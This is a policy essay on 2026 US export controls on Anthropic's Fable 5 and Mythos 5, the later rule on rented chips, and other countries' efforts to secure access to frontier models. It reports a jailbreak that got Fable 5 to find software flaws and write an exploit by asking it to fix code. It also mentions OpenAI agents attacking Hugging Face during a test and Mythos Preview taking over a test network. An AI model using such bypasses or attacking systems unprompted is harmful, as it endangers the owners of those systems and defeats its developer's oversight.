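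The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including American hospitals and banks, because it had no reliable way to check nationality immediately. An internet address gives a user's rough location but not their citizenship, and a business customer may send the requests of thousands of employees through one account. Anthropic would have had to collect passports or rely on its customers to check them.

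### What the bypass showed

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix any problems.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit demonstration, even the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the order did not deprive anyone of the ability that Amazon's researchers had demonstrated.

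Anthropic was testing its own defence, so outside support matters. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. According to SC Media, the signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* counted 54 signatories at first, and within two days there were nearly 150. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research" (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Security companies have an interest in keeping strong tools on sale, but they are also best placed to judge whether reviewing code for flaws is routine.

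The government could have raised a more serious worry, although it did not do so publicly. If one trick gets a harmless task past Fable 5's filters, another might get a dangerous one past them. The model behind those filters was the same as Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

Anthropic answered that it had set the filters to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. A trick that gets one of these requests through does not necessarily work on dangerous ones. The company worried far more about a "universal" jailbreak, a method that would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. Nobody had found one for Fable 5, but Anthropic expected somebody eventually would.

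The case for the order therefore depended on how close Amazon's bypass came to the dangerous abilities, and no public evidence suggests it came close. Anthropic was probably right that withdrawing a model over any narrow bypass would stop nearly all releases, since every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses.

Anthropic afterwards began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposed to rate a jailbreak on four things:

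1. how far it takes the user beyond existing tools;
2. how many kinds of attack it helps with;
3. how little work it takes to turn into a real attack;
4. how easily other people could find it.

Amazon's trick would score very low on the first if weaker models can do the same work, but perhaps high on the fourth, because asking a model to fix code is a fairly obvious idea. Its overall severity depends largely on how the scores are combined. Adding them may make a trick that anyone can find look serious even though it gives attackers nothing new. Multiplying them seems more sensible, because a trick that adds no capability would then have a severity of zero.

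### The terms of return

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners that the government had approved.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on 1 July. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and confine Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. Lutnick wrote on X that the talks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026).

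His letter, as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for "the Mythos or Fable models". So from July, Mythos 5 apparently stayed restricted because Anthropic had promised to restrict it, not because it needed a licence. Courts can review a licence requirement and Anthropic's competitors can study it, but a private promise gives them little information to do either.

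Anthropic also added a filter to Fable 5 that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and sent the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The company admitted that the filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Customers therefore lost some useful help to prevent Fable 5 from doing something that Haiku could also do, according to Anthropic's own evidence.

Anthropic made other promises that went further than Executive Order 14409 required. It said it would give officials early access to its safeguards as well as its models, warn them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and supply staff and computing power for their tests. It also asked for regulation that would apply equally to every frontier developer.

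### Whether a hosted answer is an export

Export controls usually concern a thing that leaves the country or how someone abroad might use it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the June order fits neither pattern well.

Lutnick relied partly on a rule that lets BIS require a licence when an item might help the military-intelligence services of particular countries, such as China and Russia. But his order covered every foreign person in the world and did not identify any military-intelligence use for the models. The Atlantic Council similarly argues that export controls can already apply to AI, but that they work by targeting defined uses, such as developing a weapon, whereas BIS withdrew a whole service from an entire class of users.

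It is also unclear whether anything was exported. Under the rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. This probably covers a foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights, but a customer only receives answers to questions and never sees the weights or the code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself count as releasing it, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

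Commerce could reply that customers can copy a model through its answers. In distillation, a developer asks a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review responds by comparing a model's answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An expert can sometimes work backwards from object code to the source code, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison works well for an ordinary customer but less well for a laboratory with thousands of accounts. Still, Commerce could have acted against such laboratories without cutting off ordinary customers.

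Not every lawyer thinks the order was unlawful. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority "plausible" and the facts "murky". He raised the possibility that a model's answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. But Lutnick restricted the models, not particular answers. He also could not easily have used the Diffusion Rule's category for model weights, which his department had stopped enforcing a year earlier.

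On 18 June the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter in which four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies, whether it had tested competing models by the same standard, and whether open-weight models had the same ability. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). The company Legion Legaltech had sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the requirement a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide.

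The Atlantic Council proposes that BIS restrict a model only after CAISI makes a written finding, and that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless there is new evidence. The time limit would not have shortened the June restriction, which lasted 18 days. The written finding would have mattered more, because CAISI would have had to explain why Fable 5 was more dangerous than the models that could do the same thing. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, adds that the government lacks milder remedies. With such remedies, it could have required Anthropic to fix the filter within a week while Fable 5 stayed available.

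### What became of the August framework

The voluntary framework was taking shape before its deadline, mostly out of public view. On 17 July CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which companies and agencies could have the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of the story, attributes this to two unnamed people and includes a White House official's denial that the government approves releases by private companies. The clearinghouse had opened that week, about two weeks late.

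The report and the denial may both be true. The June order allows the government to help choose a model's first users if the developer agrees, which is different from approving the model's release. But after 12 June every developer knew that Commerce could send it a letter too, so a company may think it unwise to refuse even though it is legally free to do so.

The deadline passed, and on 7 August Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that a new process existed but that many of its details remained confidential. Lawmakers had already attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". In late November Broadband Breakfast described the testing under the order as voluntary and run by the National Security Agency.

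Secrecy about the agency's cyber tests has some justification, since publishing a list of them would help developers train for them and show adversaries which threats concern its officials. Secrecy about how officials choose early users is harder to justify, because a rural hospital cannot apply for access if it does not know that a list of early users exists or how to qualify for it. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has suggested that CAISI could house federal testing. The Atlantic Council prefers CAISI because a standards body that works under public agreements is more open than an intelligence agency.

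### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The administration's next agreement with the industry concerned that kind of danger. Trump and six technology executives signed the accord on 29 September. It was voluntary and left the companies to police themselves, the Associated Press reported. A few days later, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

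The companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. By the end of the year, each was to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They were also to announce a process for ensuring that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027, and the companies would aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then.

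None of these commitments limits who may use a model. The accord is based on the assumption that a frontier model can be dangerous when its own developer is running it, so it focuses on how companies supervise their models. No customer took part in the Hugging Face attack, so this approach fits that case much better than a nationality rule would. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so a board can ignore an auditor who tells it that its controls are poor.

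Nvidia also signed, although it is mainly a chip company. Its main product was the subject of the government's next measure.

### The November rule on rented chips

For several years, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips but could apparently rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there sold computing time to China.

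BIS announced a rule targeting remote access to US AI chips abroad on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. Suppliers need a licence if they know their advanced chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a large amount of computing to companies from China or 21 other countries, or from Macau. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or its ultimate parent company is in China, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore also counts. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), either at one site or across sites linked to work as one. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

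The estimate is easy to check. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Dividing twelve million by 15,800 gives about 760 H100s.

Training a frontier model on that many chips would be slow. At 40% of their top speed, they would perform about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, so they would need almost 13 months to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and more than ten years to reach the 10<sup>26</sup> in California's law. But they could easily run a finished model. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter fits on 16 H100s, so the same chips could hold 47 copies of it. The chip threshold is therefore a much greater obstacle to training a new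 frontier model than to using an open-weight one.

The licence requirement can also apply to chips that are already installed. If a data centre in Brazil starts renting to Chinese customers above the threshold, it needs a licence, even if it bought the chips for another purpose. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, exporters must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. It separately required licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an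 exception for some American companies.

This rule also has legal problems. BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity was a service and so not subject to export rules. It had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited the practice, although companies openly rented out chips for three years. The agency announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

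The same rule formally abolished most of the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this included the category for model weights. Five months after ordering a company to withhold two models from every foreigner, the administration removed the only published export category written for such models. At the end of 2026, the United States had detailed public export rules for chips, but its most forceful action on models had been a private letter.

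### Why controlling chips differs from controlling a model

A chip can do only one customer's work at a time, and a factory has to make each additional chip. A government can therefore limit a rival's computing power by restricting its access to chips, without deciding which models are dangerous. This slows all of the rival's AI work, harmless or not, especially large training runs.

A control on a model targets a particular ability. If the model is hosted, the control can take effect within minutes, as it did on 12 June, whereas a chip in Malaysia keeps running whatever the US government decides. But a control on one model doesn't affect other models with the same ability, and it stops working if somebody copies the weights.

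The June order and the November rule affect quite different people:

| Customer | Order of 12 June 2026 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A German hospital that wants Fable 5 to check its software | Licence needed | Not affected |
| An Indian engineer on a work visa in California who uses Fable 5 | Licence needed | Not affected |
| A Chinese company that rents 5,000 H100s in Malaysia to train its own model | Not affected | Licence needed |
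| A Chinese criminal who runs an open-weight model on 16 rented H100s | Not affected | Probably not affected |

The chip rule is better aimed at a national rival because it does not restrict the hospital or the engineer. Like the Diffusion Rule, it is based on the assumption that AI is a source of national power that depends on computing, but it targets far fewer countries. Neither measure does much about the criminal, and repairing software is probably more useful against him than any control on access.

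Chip controls also fit the export programme better than the June order did. The United States can sell Indonesia access to hosted American models while preventing Chinese control of large clusters there. It is harder to sell a country a package of American AI after showing that access to the models can end abruptly.

### State laws on frontier developers

States have also given frontier AI its own legal category, but without restricting who may buy or use it. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, to report serious incidents to the state, and to protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

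These laws are based on the view that frontier models are unusually dangerous but that outsiders do not yet know enough about them to decide who should have them. Requiring disclosure is a reasonable response to that lack of knowledge, but it would not have protected anyone from a model whose developer accurately reported the danger and released it anyway. A state would also have trouble enforcing stricter rules on access, because most of a hosted model's customers are outside the state and foreign trade is a federal matter.

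California may go further in supervising companies. Broadband Breakfast reports that in October OpenAI supported requiring "effective shutdown controls" and annual independent audits. The state's attorney general sued the company on 16 November over how it tests its models, and OpenAI called the suit unfair.

A bipartisan draft bill from June would temporarily override some state AI laws and create a federal framework, according to Pillsbury. Its prospects became harder to judge in November, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress. They also gained six governorships, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the states may move faster than Congress.

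## Access policy in other countries

The US government's decisions in 2026 also determined which AI models people in other countries could use, and most of those countries have no frontier developer of their own. How much this matters depends on whether frontier models are interchangeable. If they are, a country that loses one supplier can switch to another. If they aren't, that country relies on the US or Chinese government for anything that only the best models can do.

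Switching between companies also gives less protection than it seems to, because the leading closed models are mostly American. A Brazilian bank that moves from Anthropic to OpenAI is less exposed to Anthropic's decisions but just as exposed to those of the US Commerce Department. To avoid both risks, it would have to use a Chinese service or download an open-weight model.

Schwab and colleagues surveyed 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, which have to govern models built by companies they "cannot license or tax". Only 22% of the provisions they found were binding law. The survey covers protection from AI's risks but not how countries secure a share of its benefits, which the researchers think many governments find more pressing. After the order of June 2026, securing those benefits included securing access to the models themselves.

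### Spreading smaller models

In early 2026, India's government argued that a country rarely needs a frontier model. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, said at Davos in January that models with 20 to 50 billion parameters could handle "nearly 95 per cent of AI use cases", according to Business Standard's *India is in top tier of AI economies, not second rung* (2026). He also warned against linking a country's power to its ownership of very large models. His ministry's account of the panel, Digital India's *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI* (2026), stresses large-scale diffusion and economic viability. In February, a paper from PIB, the government's press bureau, compared AI to the internet and mobile technology and called India's policy an "AI diffusion" strategy.

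Models of that size are cheap to run. At one byte per parameter, a 50-billion-parameter model takes up 50 gigabytes and fits on a single H100 chip, while a trillion-parameter model needs 16. India had also put together a shared pool of about 38,000 chips, which researchers and start-ups could use for roughly a third of the world price.

The 95% figure is a minister's estimate, but it is believable, since most of the work on OpenRouter in 2025 also went to models well below the best. However, it counts every use equally. A bank might have 19 uses for AI that a small model can handle, such as translating letters and sorting complaints, and one that it can't, such as finding flaws in the payment system. Small models would cover 95% of the bank's uses, but if it relied only on them, a thief could find a flaw first and steal its customers' money.

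Wide use also doesn't show who supplies the models. Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026) counted 257 models on sale in August, two of them from India, and reported that American and Chinese models did almost all of India's AI work. Vivek Raghavan, who co-founded the Indian developer Sarvam, compared this to the colonial cotton trade, in which India exported raw cotton and imported finished cloth. It now exports data and imports intelligence, he said in Business Today's *India’s ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026). Sarvam would gain from a policy of buying Indian, but his objection is fair, because a country can become more dependent on foreign suppliers as its use of AI spreads.

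The government has responded by paying for Indian models as well. In July, Vaishnaw told Parliament that it had chosen 20 proposals, 12 for large language models and eight for small ones, according to *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). It had also approved about 9.3 million hours of chip time for 237 projects. If every chip were an H100 running at 40% of its top speed, those hours would provide about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in total. That is barely above the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about an eighth of California's threshold for a single frontier model, so India was not trying to catch up with the American laboratories.

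Some outside experts think this approach is sensible. Vincent Belinga, a World Bank economist, advised India in October to spread existing AI applications and invest only selectively in frontier capabilities, according to Webindia123's *World Bank says India should scale small AI applications* (2026). Two days later, Vaishnaw was still promoting wider use of AI in farming, health and education, according to Webindia123's *PM has given guidance to democratise technology* (2026).

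In a November white paper, Ravindran and colleagues at IIT Madras proposed that organisations can get more useful work out of weaker models if they keep their records in a form that software can read, let software act on them, and can check the results. They think India's public digital systems, such as its identity and payment networks, already provide the first two. India has yet to build the means of checking results, which is the hardest part.

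### India's search for access to Mythos

The Indian government has sought access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's frontier model. Mint's *India in talks with US for 'equitable' access to Anthropic's Mythos* reported that no Indian company was among the model's first users in April. Nirmala Sitharaman, the finance minister, confirmed that officials were talking to the US government, Anthropic and companies that already had the model. Unnamed officials said the government did not want to help some Indian companies get access while others went without.

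In early June Anthropic gave a small number of Indian organisations, which it did not name, access to Mythos, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. The American order came days later. Das and Aryan (2026) reported in *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* that the order disrupted developers and security companies that had begun to build on the models. Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT services company, had announced a partnership with Anthropic the week before, with 50,000 licences for its staff.

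Pankit Desai, who runs the Indian security company Sequretek, told Das and Aryan that losing Fable 5 would hardly matter but that losing Mythos 5 was a setback. This fits the division between everyday and frontier uses, because a company can replace Fable 5 for most everyday work.

The Indian government responded with both diplomacy and substitutes. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the electronics ministry, said on 13 July that access to Mythos was a high priority, according to Business Standard's *Access to Mythos a priority, but India using other AI models too*. Meanwhile, CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, was using other models to search critical code for flaws. Krishnan said these models had 60 to 70% of Mythos's capability and called the search a dry run. Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* reports that the government also started work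 on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure.

The "60 to 70%" figure is hard to interpret. In AISI's network test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 73% as many steps on average as Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview also took over the whole network, which Opus 4.6 never did, so by that measure Opus 4.6 was 0% as capable. The step count is probably more relevant to CERT-In's work, because a defender benefits from finding and repairing most of the flaws. However, the flaws that CERT-In misses may be the ones that only a Mythos-class model would find.

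Krishnan also said that the United States had export controls on such products. But the licence requirement had formally ended two weeks earlier, and only Anthropic's promise seems to have kept Mythos 5 restricted. A foreign government can ask for a licence or protest against a refusal, but it has no obvious way to appeal against a private company's promise. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told the Financial Express (*India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*) that India should ask for the treatment allies get, or at least a transparent framework, rather than case-by-case favours.

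### What unequal access costs

*The Making of a Mythos*, an article from IDSA, a defence research institute in New Delhi, is analysis rather than official policy. It accepts the logic of Project Glasswing, since a public release would have helped attackers. But it objects that a private company chose the participants at its own discretion, with no basis in treaty or law, and that most of them were American companies that already had good AI and security. It also reports that a small group of outsiders gained access to Mythos through a contractor on the day Anthropic announced the programme.

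IDSA weighs four options for India:

- Buying access is the fastest, but it is expensive and lasts only while the seller and its government agree to it.
- Indian IT companies that already work with Microsoft and Google could pass on what those companies learn from Mythos. The foreign partners would still decide how much to share.
- Replacing foreign software would give India the most control. It would also be slow, and the defence ministry's own operating system, which it began developing in 2021 to replace Windows, has reached only a few of the ministry's systems.
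- Running Indian or open-weight models inside the country would be a compromise, with weaker tools at first.

Its most useful point is that access to Mythos would not fix India's slowness in repairing known flaws. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack two months before the attack, but the Indian machines that were hit either had not installed it or ran outdated software. A model that reports thousands of serious flaws could overwhelm an organisation that is already slow to repair them. Indian banks have also built layers of their own software around slow central systems, so each repair takes longer.

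This weakens but doesn't remove the case for putting diplomacy first. A hospital that is slow to install software fixes would benefit more from hiring technicians than from access to Mythos. The operator of a national payment system, with competent security staff and code that nobody else uses, might benefit a great deal from access.

### Bargaining for access at the G7

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both of Anthropic's models were offline. They discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. The partners, which could be countries or companies, would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences.

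Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that it is also in America's interest for Europeans to be able to use the best models safely, because the European and American financial systems are interconnected. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, wanted the technology's potential to be "available for all countries", according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). He also said that Europe had to catch up.

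French President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials had recognised the dangers of frontier models but called their response "strictly nationalist", according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He warned that nobody would buy American AI if the US government might switch it off at any moment, and he promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

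Macron's warning appeals to American self-interest, which makes it a better argument than a plea for fairness. But it works best for everyday models, which customers can replace. A bank that wants Mythos has no alternative, so its threat to leave is not very convincing. The allies therefore had less bargaining power over Mythos, the model they wanted most, than over other models.

The summit produced no agreement on access. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* adds that Washington rejected a request for a bilateral exemption. Before the order, Anthropic had given access through Glasswing to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including France, Germany, Japan and India, so the allies were partly asking to regain access they had just lost.

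The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, suggested a US-led alliance to set rules for AI, and Canada supported it (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Such an alliance could give its members predictable access, but it would leave the US government in charge of the rules.

Macron expected progress within weeks. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but there is no sign that the summit caused this, since Anthropic had negotiated its own terms with the Commerce Department. In mid-July India was still waiting for Mythos 5.

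### Regulating models built elsewhere

The European Union has the most developed legal category for powerful models. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it is capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU, for example to public health or security. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users.

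Developers of such models have to test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the weights from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model in the EU or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (almost $2 billion for a company with a turnover of $65 billion) or €15 million, whichever is higher.

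None of this gives Europeans a right to use a frontier model. The Commission could keep Mythos out of Europe, but it could neither make Anthropic sell it there nor overrule the US government. The duties might even delay a European release if a developer decided to serve other markets first.

Schwab and colleagues discuss whether Europe's rules can influence models elsewhere. One argument is that they won't, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and merely give European customers more documents. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so building a separate version for each market would cost too much. The second argument seems right for tests and protection against theft, since a developer needs to do this work only once and every customer benefits. Filters are different because a company that hosts its model can easily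 turn them on for one country and off for another.

The Commission also wants to reduce Europe's dependence. In June it proposed laws to support European cloud, AI and chip companies, and it plans large computing centres called "gigafactories". Critics told Reuters that Europe remained years behind. The computing centres would help Europeans run models from any developer, but to replace Mythos, Europe would also need a laboratory able to train a substitute.

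### Testing other countries' models

Britain has chosen to learn about frontier models early through AISI, which tested Mythos Preview and helped test the safeguards on Fable 5 before that model's release. The developers cooperate voluntarily, and AISI cannot stop a release. This is typical of the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues surveyed, almost all of which lacked the power to act on their results.

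The arrangement gives developers expert testing from a government with no competing product, and Britain learns what attackers may soon be able to do. Before the autumn Budget, the Treasury promised AISI another £120 million, according to Nation.Cymru's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. Ben Spencer, who speaks on AI for the opposition, criticised much of the government's approach but wanted AISI to keep its "advance access to AI models".

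However, a testing institute's access does not extend to the country's hospitals. The June order covered every foreign person, with no exception for Britain despite its skill at testing. The Treasury also planned a £70 million centre that would use AI to detect threats to British networks, presumably because early knowledge is most valuable if somebody can act on it.

OpenAI's technology found a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and 32 British government services went offline for a time as people rushed to deal with it. Experts from the National Cyber Security Centre worked with OpenAI to contain the damage. The response depended on OpenAI's help but did not require Britain to have a frontier developer of its own.

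Official warnings became sharper in November. The cyber security centre said Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, asked for more international cooperation in testing new models. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, planned to tell a parliamentary committee that frontier models brought "huge risks" and were advancing "much faster than anyone expected", according to Cyprus Mail. Like Bailey, he wanted more cooperation between governments, which is a natural aim for a country that tests models but can't control their release.

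### Building at home or renting

Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, told a conference in Montreal in September that if Canada does not press ahead with AI at home, it will have to rent it from its neighbours (Reynolds, 2026, *Build out artificial intelligence here or ‘rent’ from neighbours, AI minister says*). Other speakers there recommended both building AI at home and cooperating with trusted allies. Canada's support for a US-led alliance suggests that its government also wants both.

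Renting access to a frontier model can be reasonable. Most companies rent offices and accept the risk because a lease gives them notice before they have to leave. Anthropic's foreign customers got almost no notice in June. A treaty or contract that guaranteed six months' notice, except in an emergency, would remove much of the risk for a tax office or a factory, and would cost far less than building a frontier model. But the US government would probably call the next case an emergency too.

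*UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) summarises an interview with George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. Williamson warned that political or commercial pressures could cut off access to foreign AI, and said that Britain needed some AI it could use without anyone's permission. He argued that his institute could not match the budgets of the big laboratories but could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups. The government is the institute's main funder, but these were Williamson's views, not a government plan.

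The government's sovereign AI fund, which supports British AI companies, was to get another £60 million, with a further £60 million for contracts to use the technology in places such as the National Health Service. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion, over a thousand times the increase for the fund. That increase can help a company that makes chips, security tools or medical software, but it can't pay for a replacement for Mythos, and the government does not claim that it will.

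Besides building a model or renting access to one, a country can download an open-weight model and keep it. But the best open models in 2026 were Chinese, so the supply of new ones depended on Beijing.

### China's open models

China has treated AI as a general technology that should spread widely. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and supports open-source development. Chinese companies have published most of the leading open-weight models, which anyone abroad can run without US permission.

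In mid-2026 there were signs that this might change. A column in Business Standard on 10 July relayed reports that China's commerce ministry had met large technology companies to discuss whether and how to restrict exports of their best models. According to Reuters, officials also wanted to limit who could invest in Chinese AI start-ups. Legal scholars had discussed a law that might let Beijing confine frontier systems to China or withhold them from the public.

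These were reports of discussions, and open releases continued. GLM-5.3, for example, was out by late August. So China had evidently not imposed a general ban on publishing strong models by then, although it could still restrict later ones.

According to the column, the motive was more likely a real concern about security than an economic one, because cheap models had helped China extend its economic influence. But a government could also restrict exports for commercial reasons once it thinks its companies can charge foreigners for something they now give away.

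A Chinese ban on releasing open models would not disable the copies people already have, but those copies would fall further behind the frontier. If open models are four months behind when the releases stop, a country that relies on them will be ten months behind six months later, unless developers elsewhere release better ones.

### Keeping a fallback

In an editorial reprinted by Hindustan Times, The Economist advises other countries not to try to catch up with the American laboratories. It considers any effort with a much smaller budget hopeless, and cites Quaero, a largely forgotten Franco-German rival to Google. Most countries can build data centres, however. These let a country run AI on sensitive data, protect it from a sudden loss of computing power, and allow it to switch to open-weight models if America cuts off access to the best models.

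According to the editorial, the main obstacles are permits and electricity. It reports that a new data centre waits an average of two years for a grid connection in the United States, three in Britain and India, and longer still in South Korea and Germany. It argues that governments do not need to pay subsidies, because AI companies badly want more computing power, and that in return for data centres the companies might even promise a country the same models Americans get.

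A country with its own data centre still depends on the United States, since the best chips are American too, but in a different way. The US government can refuse to sell it more chips, but can't easily switch off the ones already installed.

Whether an open-weight model is an adequate fallback depends on the task:

| Task for an Indian organisation | If American hosted models disappear |
|---|---|
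| Translating letters about benefits | A small local model is enough |
| Writing ordinary software | An open-weight model is probably enough, with some loss of quality |
| Removing flaws from widely used software, such as Windows | Organisations abroad that still have the best model can make the repairs, and India has to install them |
| Finding flaws in a national payment system | Nobody abroad is likely to do it, and an open-weight model may miss some |

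The advice is good for the first two tasks, which probably include most uses of AI. For the third, India needs technicians more than it needs a model. Ravindran and colleagues recommend a similar division, in which India adopts other countries' defences against shared threats and saves its own effort for threats particular to India.

The payment system is the hard case. Suppose selected organisations get a new model in January and an equivalent open-weight model appears in June. An Indian payment company that relies on open models can start looking for flaws only in June, when attackers can too. If it needs three months to find and repair them, it is exposed until September. With access in January, it would have finished in April, two months before attackers had the tool. A data centre can't give the company this head start, but it does let the company begin in June instead of first waiting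 three years for a grid connection.

India could ask for access for only a few such organisations, which Washington could grant more easily than access for everyone. But Krishnan wants the most sensitive code to stay on computers inside India, and Anthropic is unlikely to want to hand over the weights of Mythos. A data centre in India, run by an American company under Indian inspection, might satisfy both. That would be a better use for some of the new buildings than another attempt at a national frontier model. Washington could still switch the model off, but the organisations using it would keep the repairs they had already made.
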